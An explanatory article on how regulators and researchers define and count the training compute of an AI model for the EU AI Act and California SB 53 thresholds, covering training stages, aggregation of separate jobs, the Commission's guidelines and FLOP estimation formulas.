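# Defining a single AI training run for compute-threshold reporting

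## Compute thresholds and the stages of training a model

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, above which the developer takes on extra legal duties, typically notifying the authorities and doing some form of safety assessment. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and SB 53, a California law of 2025, sets it at 10^26. Applying either law requires adding up the operations that belong to one model. This is difficult because many separate computing jobs, spread over months, go into a current model, and some of those jobs contribute to more than one model.

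### Operations, parameters and checkpoints

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. This total is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers quote, which is in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chips a week, and 10^26 FLOP about 530,000. Chips run below their rated speed in real training, so the true numbers are higher.

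A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Training adjusts the parameters in repeated steps, which for a language model go roughly as follows. In the forward pass, the computer runs text through the model to get a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. It then compares this prediction with the actual next token and expresses the error as a number, the loss. In the backward pass, it works back through the same arithmetic to find, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the cycle with new text. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models have processed tens of trillions of tokens this way, over more than 100 days.

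A finished model needs only forward passes to write text. This matters for counting compute because part of the work behind a new model is generating training material with an older one. That can take a great many operations without changing any parameters.

Training that uses thousands of chips for three months will occasionally fail, so developers periodically save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, and resume from the latest one after a crash. A developer can also test a checkpoint, release it, store it for a year, give it to another company, or continue training from it in two different directions. The parameters include no record of how many operations were used to train them, so anyone who wants the total has to consult the developer's logs.

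### From pre-training to later updates

The first large stage is pre-training, in which the model learns general abilities by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Developers usually do smaller test runs beforehand to choose the architecture and data. The pre-trained model can continue a text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant.

All later training of the same model is called post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a person, an automatic check, or a reward model (a separate model used only for scoring) scores them. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers often alternate between these methods, and the order varies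 between laboratories.

Then the company releases the model. Running it for users, known as inference, does not train it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that inference across hundreds of millions of users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. Training usually continues after release. The developer may train the released checkpoint further and publish an update, under the old name or a new one. Outsiders, called downstream modifiers, may also train the model further if they can get its parameters or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

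The balance of compute between the stages has shifted toward post-training since legislators wrote the EU threshold. According to a 2025 post by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public database of training compute, and policy writers from Google DeepMind, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of the total when the AI Act was being drafted. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. But the post puts the growth of compute for reasoning training, a form of post-training that relies on reinforcement learning, at about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. That growth has to slow once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's budget,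 but by then a count that ends with pre-training would leave out most of the training compute.

### Why regulators count operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, because it has to settle the model's size and the amount of data, and book the chips, before the main training job starts. Regulators could instead test each model for dangerous abilities, but a test needs a finished or nearly finished model, and by then the developer has spent the money and may be weeks from release.

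Training compute also helps predict what a model will be able to do. According to scaling laws, a model's loss falls smoothly as developers increase compute, parameters and data together. Practical abilities improve less evenly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could hardly do arithmetic at lower levels of training compute, but its scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The relationship between compute and ability also changes over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year.

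Outsiders can also check the figure if they have access to records. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many ran and for how long, and Heim and Koessler note that it can confirm a declared total without disclosing the developer's proprietary details. Without records, outsiders have to rely on estimates, and the *AI Index* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. For many such models, Epoch AI therefore infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it tried the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be estimated at 1.3 × 10^26. Such estimates can sort models by order of magnitude, but they can't show whether a model near a threshold has crossed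 it.

Critics doubt that the number deserves this much weight. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the Canadian AI company Cohere, draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, then the head of its research arm. It argues that compute is a weak guide to capability and a weaker one to risk, partly because Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, performs worse than a model with 8 billion. That example compares size rather than compute, and a small model can use a lot of training compute if its dataset is large. The post by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers raises a stronger objection, that a FLOP in one stage can add far more capability than a FLOP in another. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% more compute than GPT-4o, the model they believe it was built from, yet it scored 77% against 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. They add that current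 counts omit the compute used for teacher and reward models, and that tools such as web search make a model more capable after training has ended.

Defenders of thresholds concede most of this. Heim and Koessler treat the threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look, after which tests on the model itself determine what its developer must do. Epoch AI and its co-writers accept a version of this argument, since the strongest abilities will probably keep appearing where developers use the most compute. The argument works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers lose some time on paperwork and tests, but less well for dangerous models that fall below it, including because of an incomplete compute count, since nobody examines them.

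### The two thresholds and how many models pass them

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to notify the European Commission. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue over $500 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, also used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Thresholds proposed for international agreements vary more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds, ranging from 10^22 FLOP for monitoring or licensing to 10^27 FLOP for a ban.

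Epoch AI's public list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, but its entries stop in mid-2025. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The numbers for 2026 are surely higher. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were about to pass the EU threshold within months. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projects about ten models above the Californian threshold by 2026 and about thirty by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

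Any count of models above a compute threshold depends on what is treated as one model. Epoch AI's projection counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator who counted every released version would count two.

### Two jobs and one threshold

Suppose a developer runs two training jobs, A and B, of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each. Either job alone is six times the EU threshold, so how they relate hardly matters there. Each job is below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^26. Whether the developer has a frontier model under California's rules therefore depends on whether A and B count toward the same total.

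Heim and Koessler count resistance to evasion among the merits of compute thresholds, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model. But a developer who uses the full 1.2 × 10^26 operations and reports them as two totals of 6 × 10^25 can stay under the threshold without weakening the model.

The operation counts cannot settle the matter, because they are the same whatever A and B have to do with each other. Nor is there an agreed standard to fall back on. Researchers commonly mean the final pre-training run when they speak of training compute, while lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento chose a cumulative total that takes in later stages as well. So it comes down to what the jobs did, and there are a good many possibilities:

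- B continues from a checkpoint of A. If a crash interrupted the work for an hour, few people would speak of two runs. It is less obvious if the developer waits half a year and changes the data in between, or if it starts two different models from the same checkpoint, so that A belongs to the lineage of both (the chain of earlier stages and models from which a model descends).
- A is pre-training and B is reinforcement learning on the result. Heim and Koessler would count 6 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which makes it 1.2 × 10^26.
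- A produces a model that then helps to teach the model in B. It may write training text for it, which is synthetic data, or B may train its model to imitate the outputs of the one from A, which is distillation. No parameters pass from one to the other. Even so, the model from B ends up with abilities that the operations in A paid for.
- A and B train two models separately, and the developer afterwards combines their parameters into one. This is model merging, and the combining step itself costs next to nothing.
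- A different company runs B, as a downstream modifier of the model from A. Neither company has used more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP itself.
- A goes wrong. The developer throws the parameters away and sets up B with the lessons it learned.
- A and B are unrelated, say a speech recogniser and a weather model, and adding them together would be absurd.

A developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose the description that gives the smaller total, and a loose definition lets it do so without lying. Lawmakers can respond with an aggregation rule, which counts several pieces of work as one for the threshold. If the rule is too narrow, developers can still avoid the threshold by splitting the work into A and B, but a rule that is too broad would count the speech recogniser and the weather model together as one frontier model. The rule also applies only to jobs that the regulator knows about.

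## What current laws and proposals count

Most laws apply the compute threshold to a model, however many runs went into making it. For jobs A and B, the legal question is therefore whether both belong to the same model and whether the law counts the kind of work each job did. The laws' wording differs enough on these points that one model can have several correct compute totals. Researchers and an industry body have proposed general tests, partly because the laws leave so much open.

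### The wording of the laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 had the loosest wording. It required reports on "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The order did not list the stages of training that count, and it left the Commerce Department to set more exact technical conditions. If A was pre-training and B was reinforcement learning on the result, a developer could have argued in good faith that the total was 6 × 10^25 FLOP or that it was 1.2 × 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had settled which stages count.

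The EU's AI Act comes closer to a definition. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", the legal ground for the systemic-risk duties, when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The word "cumulative" rules out counting only the last or largest job. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, explains what the total covers. Work counts if it is "intended to enhance" what the model can do and takes place "prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties of their own.

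The list is open-ended, so a developer cannot leave out reinforcement learning just because it isn't named. Synthetic data generation is on the list even though it changes no parameters, so the total can include operations performed by a different model. "Intended" makes the developer's purpose relevant, which is hard to check from outside. "Prior to deployment" seems to stop the count at release. If a developer releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains it with another 4 × 10^24, on a literal reading the model stays under the threshold permanently, although the version on sale took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

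California's SB 53 has no such cut-off. Its total starts with "the original training run" and adds the compute for later changes that the developer makes to a "preceding foundation model". The law names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as such changes, and also covers "other material modifications". A foundation model is, roughly, one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so a weather model would not qualify. If A is the original run and B trains the same model further, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, whether B starts the next day or half a year after release.

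The Californian wording also has gaps. The law does not put a number on "material", so a developer has to judge whether a small update counts. The definition does not mention synthetic data or teacher models, so the same model can have a smaller total under California law than under EU law. The phrase "preceding foundation model" is not limited to the developer's own earlier models, so on its face, a company that trains someone else's model further may have to add the original developer's compute to its own.

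New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, along with cheaper models distilled from them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the basis of amendments that moved it closer to California's law. A cost test makes it even more important to define a model's total, because the developer must then know which costs, as well as which operations, count toward the model.

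### How the European Commission reads the AI Act

The most detailed official account of what to count is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a general rule, the Commission wants providers (the AI Act's word for developers who put a model on the market) to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", in particular any that contributes directly to parameter updates. The Commission says it can't give a complete list because training methods vary too much and change too quickly.

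This rule replaces the recital's test of purpose with a test of effect. Under the guidelines, compute used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests counts because the training changes the parameters, even if the developer says the work was purely for safety and not meant to enhance capabilities.

The Commission also lists compute that providers may leave out of the total. This includes evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because they only measure the model. It also includes research that improves the model only through what the developer's staff learned from it. If A went wrong and the developer kept only what its staff learned, the model from B has a total of 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

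Those exceptions fit the general rule reasonably well, but others do not. Training a teacher model adds to what its student can do, yet the Commission lets the student's provider leave out that compute. The exceptions are therefore best understood as policy choices, and the Commission warns that the list may change as the technology changes.

#### One model from pre-training onward

To add up a model's compute, a developer also has to know where the model begins and ends. The Commission acknowledges that this is difficult when developers routinely distil, compress and merge models, so it interprets "model" broadly. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the "large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds general capabilities from a large amount of data. The lifecycle then includes everything the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, does to the model, before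 or after release.

A developer therefore cannot restart the count by giving an update a new name or by paying a contractor to perform B. Smaller or more efficient versions of a general-purpose model also remain general-purpose models, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

Counting compute over the whole lifecycle also changes the answer for the developer that released its model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below 10^25, they should keep monitoring actual and expected compute throughout the lifecycle and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has met or will meet the threshold. The further 4 × 10^24 FLOP would trigger a notification, despite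 the words "prior to deployment" in the recital. The two texts are consistent if each updated version counts as a separate deployment, so that all work before the update is included, but the Commission does not say this explicitly.

However, the count can start before the lifecycle does. A developer may spend months generating private training text before pre-training begins. That work falls outside the lifecycle as the Commission describes it, but the compute it uses still counts toward the cumulative total because the text contributes to what the model can do.

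A different company that trains the model further on its own account becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this condition as exceptional. Company B in the earlier example easily meets it, because it uses another 6 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as the original model.

#### Two meanings of "training compute"

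The guidelines use the term "training compute" in two ways. It means the cumulative total for assessing whether a model passes the 10^25 threshold and for any model that has systemic risk. For all other models, it means only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, which excludes generating synthetic data.

The narrower meaning applies when deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all, and so subject to the Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright. Under the Commission's indicative test, the model must have taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Suppose a small company uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train a language model and another 5 × 10^22 to generate private training text for it. The cumulative total is 1.3 × 10^23, but only the 8 × 10^22 used for training counts toward this test, so the model falls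 below the threshold.

The Commission probably chose the narrow count to keep the test easy. It wants conditions that are "simple to check" because many small companies have to apply them. A company usually knows how much data it trained on and how large its model is. A developer anywhere near 10^25 FLOP has the staff and the records for a fuller count.

The Commission also applies the indicative test to models like the speech recogniser and the weather model, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. It concludes that neither is a general-purpose model if it can do only its narrow task. Neither therefore belongs in a general-purpose model's total, so a regulator needs no special rule against adding them together.

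The consultation draft proposed a value of 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it to 10^23 after deciding that its smaller example models, which universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, did not represent those the Act should cover.

The result of the one-third test depends on which meaning of "training compute" applies. Consider a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of direct training and 2 × 10^24 of private data generation. Its cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^25 puts it over the systemic-risk threshold, so "training compute" means the cumulative figure, and an outside company becomes a provider at about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If only direct training counted, the company would become a provider at 3.0 × 10^24. The difference is small here, but it grows with the share of compute that does not update parameters directly.

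#### Legal force and changes since 2025

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines' interpretation, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. So far the Commission's AI Office has worked mainly through technical talks with companies and expects to continue doing so, according to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a report by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Developers and officials may therefore settle many borderline counts in private before any reach a court.

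A provider above the threshold can also argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or otherwise poses no systemic risk. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and does not accept planned safeguards as a reason for exemption. It also considers how far the total exceeds 10^25, so an exemption is harder to justify at 1.2 × 10^26 than at 1.2 × 10^25.

Changes to the threshold itself were under discussion in 2026. LexisNexis (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, relying on the news service MLex, that an internal Commission note from early in the year listed a review of the threshold among the priorities. By April, Bertuzzi wrote, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. In May, the Commission's page for the guidelines still offered only the July 2025 text. Raising the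 threshold would not settle what to count toward it.

### Proposed tests for what belongs in the total

One argument for Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training is that fine-tuning used relatively little compute in 2024. Another is that researchers have measured the link between compute and ability best for pre-training. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) discuss that evidence in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an outside study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute predicted text better.

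Compute is less closely linked to ability after pre-training. In one cited experiment, extra training on synthetic data raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original compute. Adding such operations to the pre-training total combines two quantities that relate to ability differently, so there is a case for leaving them out if the total is meant to predict ability.

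Leaving them out also made little difference at the time. Erben and colleagues estimate that the supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, against 3.8 × 10^25 for pre-training. But they put the post-training share of DeepSeek-R1's compute at about 20%. The pre-training-only count therefore suited the models of 2024 better than later ones. Erben and colleagues add that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. Heim is an author of both studies, although the JRC study notes that not every author agrees with every claim in it.

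The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, published guidance in 2024 that counts end-to-end training, from the start of pre-training through the later stages that produce the finished version. If A is pre-training and B is reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers already have the records for this count because they have to plan and pay for these jobs anyway, and companies that follow the same guidance report comparable figures. Erben and colleagues treat the guidance as a baseline with industry support, but argue that it needs additions to cover everything the EU means by "cumulative" and to keep up with new training methods.

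#### The JRC study's two questions

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators include compute by default and require a reason for leaving any out. Their worry is that a rule based on a list of techniques would need constant revision. For doubtful cases they propose two questions, and a yes to either puts the compute in the total:

1. Does the computation directly update the parameters of the final model?
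2. Does it create inputs for training that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned Go by playing against itself, shows why one question is not enough. Searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the resulting move took about 10^11, some 500 times less. The first question alone would leave out the search, and so nearly all of the compute. The second question includes the search because the positions it produced reflected how well the program played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

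The answer to the second question depends on whether someone could reuse the result. The compute used to produce prompts, answers and scores stays out of the total if they would serve equally well for another model, just as the work of writing an ordinary dataset does. The paper applies this test to a late training step of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, in which the model learns to prefer the better of two answers. It leaves out the collection of answers and scores, which other developers could use, but includes the calculations that an earlier version of the same model performs on the chosen answers, because those results are useless for any other model.

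In practice the test is narrower than "include by default" suggests. The study says elsewhere that the bar for including a technique should be high, so that monitoring stays affordable. Its questions leave out most synthetic data generation, though it acknowledges that recital 111 names this as something to count. The Commission's guidelines, published the same year, follow the recital and ask providers to count the compute used to generate data that is not publicly accessible.

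The study also proposes an allowance for minor items. A developer could leave techniques out of detailed tracking by certifying that together they took less than 20% of total training compute. The regulator could still ask for a full account of a particular technique, and its compute would then be added to the total. The Tülu step is far below the limit, at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP against 4 × 10^25 for the whole model. A regulator might still want a full account of it, because it raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 with almost no compute.

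The 20% comes from measurement error. Two common ways to estimate training compute differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across a set of 23 estimates. The geometric mean of the two differs from each by a factor of about 1.18, which the paper rounds up to 20%. It argues that more precision is unnecessary when thresholds are ten times apart.

An allowance for untracked compute works well for a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP but less well for one just below a threshold. A developer that tracks 9 × 10^25 FLOP but leaves out a fifth of the true total has used about 1.13 × 10^26, and has crossed California's threshold without reporting it. Measurement error can raise or lower the total, whereas omissions only lower it, and the developer chooses them. An allowance would be safer if it ended once the tracked total came within about 20% of a threshold.

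#### The argument for a broad count

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that technical ambiguities in the accounting become loopholes and that narrow counts encourage developers to game them. If a rule leaves out some kind of work, a developer near the threshold can shift effort to that work.

Evasion therefore weakens a model, as Heim and Koessler expect, only if the count covers every effective way to spend compute on the model. If a rule counts only pre-training, the developer of A and B can shrink pre-training, expand reinforcement learning, and report 6 × 10^25 FLOP or less, with little or no loss of ability. The same applies to any other uncounted stage once developers learn to use it well.

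Erben and colleagues acknowledge that every definition creates an incentive for designs that comply on paper while avoiding its purpose. They object, however, that a much broader count would be impossible to apply. If a developer uses several outside models to score answers, nobody knows how much of the compute behind those models contributed to the new model's abilities. The developer may not even know how much compute the outside models used, because another company trained them and sells access over the internet. Counting all the compute behind every contributing model would also push many small models over the threshold, and they want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced.

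That objection is convincing for compute that other companies used, but much less so for work the developer did itself. The developer has logs for its own data generation and reward models, and those operations can be counted as easily as those of pre-training. The study also defends excluding reusable data as equal treatment, since a developer that bought the same data elsewhere would have nothing to count. The exclusion is fair to both developers, but it leaves the regulator with two totals that are too low.

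A broad count could discourage safety work, since a developer close to a threshold might well skip safety training if every operation counted. Casper, Bailey and Schreier also want accounting rules that do not discourage developers from reducing risks. Erben and colleagues nevertheless advise against exempting safety training, because safety techniques can make a model more capable and safety training is often hard to distinguish from capability training. The Commission's position seems a workable compromise. Developers can test a model as much as they like without adding to the total, but any training that changes its parameters counts.

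The following table compares the rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Included in the total | Left out or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 10^26 FLOP (revoked) | Computing power used to train the model | Which stages count |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Work intended to enhance capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation | Training after release, on a literal reading |
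| Commission guidelines, 10^25 FLOP (not binding) | All compute that contributes to capabilities, over the whole lifecycle | Evaluations, lessons learned by staff, training of teacher models |
| Commission guidelines, 10^23 FLOP (not binding) | Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates | Synthetic data generation |
| California SB 53, 10^26 FLOP | Original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Synthetic data and teacher models, which the definition does not mention |
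| Heim and Koessler | Pre-training | All post-training |
| Frontier Model Forum | End-to-end training of the model | Work outside the model's own training |
| Erben and colleagues | Parameter updates, and training inputs that depend on the model's current state | Reusable data, discarded branches, minor items up to 20% |
| Casper, Bailey and Schreier | A broad count, to close loopholes | How much inherited compute to attribute |

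For the most common sequence, pre-training followed by reinforcement learning on the resulting model, nearly all of these laws and proposals now add together the operations that update the parameters in both stages. Only Heim and Koessler's proposal clearly separates the two stages. The laws and proposals differ mainly over operations that shape a model without changing its parameters, such as generating its training text or training its teacher model.

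Outsiders can't tell how much compute the uncounted work uses. Erben and colleagues write that among the makers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute, so much of their advice draws on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. If uncounted work makes up 2% of a typical model's compute, the choice of test hardly matters, but if it makes up half, a narrow test misses models well above the threshold. Regulators could find out by requiring each developer to report its total compute by stage, including the stages that the current rule leaves out. They could then change the rule without asking developers to reconstruct old figures.

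## Measuring the operations in a run

Developers need an operation count for each job that a rule adds together. They calculate it from quantities they already track, working either from the chips (how many ran, how fast and for how long) or from the model (how large it is and how much data it processed). The European Commission sets out both methods in an annex to its guidelines. Providers may use either, or another method if the result is accurate enough.

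### Estimating from the chips

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second, from the manufacturer's data sheet.
- U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the chips reach on average.

N × L is chip-time, so a developer that knows it used 200,000 chip-hours does not need to know how many chips ran at once. If the number of chips changes partway through, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

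As an example, the Commission estimates the operations used to train an image generator it calls Model B. The model's published description lists 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or 200,000 × 3,600 = 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation, the total is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

The 50% utilisation figure is an assumption. At 45%, Model B would come to 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP and fall below the 10^23 threshold in the Commission's test for general-purpose models. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. If the same range held for Model B, its total could be from 4.3 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

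A developer knows the utilisation of chips it controls far better than an outsider does, but it may have no chip records for work run on another company's system. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would let it estimate the operations in that work from the market price of compute and other evidence, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset. They want the developer to document each estimate in a report that auditors can check.

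### Estimating from the model

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of full passes (a forward and a backward pass together) by the number of operations in one full pass. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. In a dense transformer, which uses every parameter for every token, the calculation shrinks to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

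The 6 is about how many operations the computer does per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, multiplying an incoming number by the parameter and adding the product to a running sum. The backward pass takes about four. A multiplication and an addition carry the error signal back to the previous layer of the model. The other two operations calculate how the loss would change if this parameter changed, and add the result to a total for the whole batch of text. Adjusting the parameter takes a few more operations, but only once per batch, which can contain millions of tokens.

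Forward passes alone therefore take about 2 × P × D operations. This figure applies when a model processes or generates text without being trained on it.

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, for example to train an existing language model to handle images without affecting its other abilities. According to Erben and colleagues, a frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six, because the computer skips the two used to calculate how to change that parameter. Freezing 90% of the parameters therefore reduces the total by only 30%.

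The Commission applies the formula to Model A, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Model C has only 600 million parameters, but its operation count is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. D counts a token every time the model trains on it. Model G's developer had 61 billion tokens of text and trained on them 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

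#### What the shortcut leaves out

The formula omits most of the operations in attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to others in the same text. These operations increase with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on passages of 131,000. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

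That is small, but it would narrowly fail the industry's own standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* accepts approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5%. This allowance is meant for minor items such as the additions that adjust each layer's output.

The Commission limits the shortcut to "large" models, meaning those with far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context. As written, this excludes almost no models. A model with a billion parameters would qualify even with an input context of a million tokens. The drafters probably meant the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token, which is usually in the thousands. Under that reading, the condition would exclude models trained on very long texts. Erben and colleagues also recommend a more detailed formula for such training.

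### A worked example

Suppose a developer builds a dense language model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and pre-trains it on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. Its pre-training takes:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This example model will also go through the later stages of training, for which two per-token figures are useful. Training it on one token takes 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, and having it read or write one token without learning takes 8 × 10^11 FLOP.

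The hardware-based method can convert the total into chips and days. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, the job needs 9 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 87 days on 12,000 chips.

Pre-training alone takes the example model to 3.6 times the EU threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission. The model could use another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP that count under California's law before reaching that state's threshold.

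### Choices that change the total

#### Number formats

Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Each halving makes the arithmetic less precise but typically doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation once, whatever the format. Erben and colleagues support this by observing that a model trained in 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit numbers. If regulators counted a 16-bit operation as half an operation, a developer could halve its total by switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, with almost no loss in model quality.

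The number format affects H, since a chip has a different peak speed for each format, but it does not appear in 6 × P × D. Suppose the developer of the example model uses 8-bit numbers, finishes in half the chip-time, and then looks up the peak speed for 16 bits. The formula gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, half the real figure. A developer that changes format during training has to use the peak speed for the format used in each phase. If jobs in different formats share the same chips, separating them may be impossible. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format in that case, which may overstate the total but won't understate it.

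Formats of about one bit are a harder case. BitNet, an experimental design, uses far simpler arithmetic than usual for its main calculations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could then fall to as little as 0.16, which would put the example model at 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. But they get the 0.16 from energy use, comparing 0.20 picojoules for a BitNet multiplication and addition with 7.66 for the ordinary 16-bit pair. BitNet still performs both operations, so under a rule that counts all operations equally, the energy saving should not lower the total. The Commission's text leaves some doubt here because it refers only to floating-point precision, whereas the Frontier Model Forum explicitly includes integer operations.

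#### Mixture-of-experts models

Much of a mixture-of-experts model consists of blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Erben and colleagues therefore count only the active parameters, the ones a token uses. The Commission offers its shortcut only for dense models, so a provider training a mixture-of-experts model has to work out the operations per pass, which also excludes the inactive experts.

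If the developer had built the example model as a mixture of experts with the same 4 × 10^11 parameters, of which 5 × 10^10 were active for any token, pre-training would have taken 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under half the EU threshold. Because a mixture of experts actually uses fewer operations, a published parameter count is a poor guide to compute unless the developer also gives the number of active parameters.

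#### Multiplying by zero

A developer may also set individual parameters to zero to reduce computation. Nvidia chips support a pattern in which half the parameters in each small group are zero and the chip skips them. Erben and colleagues leave the skipped operations out of their count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would count multiplications by zero that chips still carry out. They note that this often happens, for instance when developers randomly switch off parts of a model during training to make it learn more robustly.

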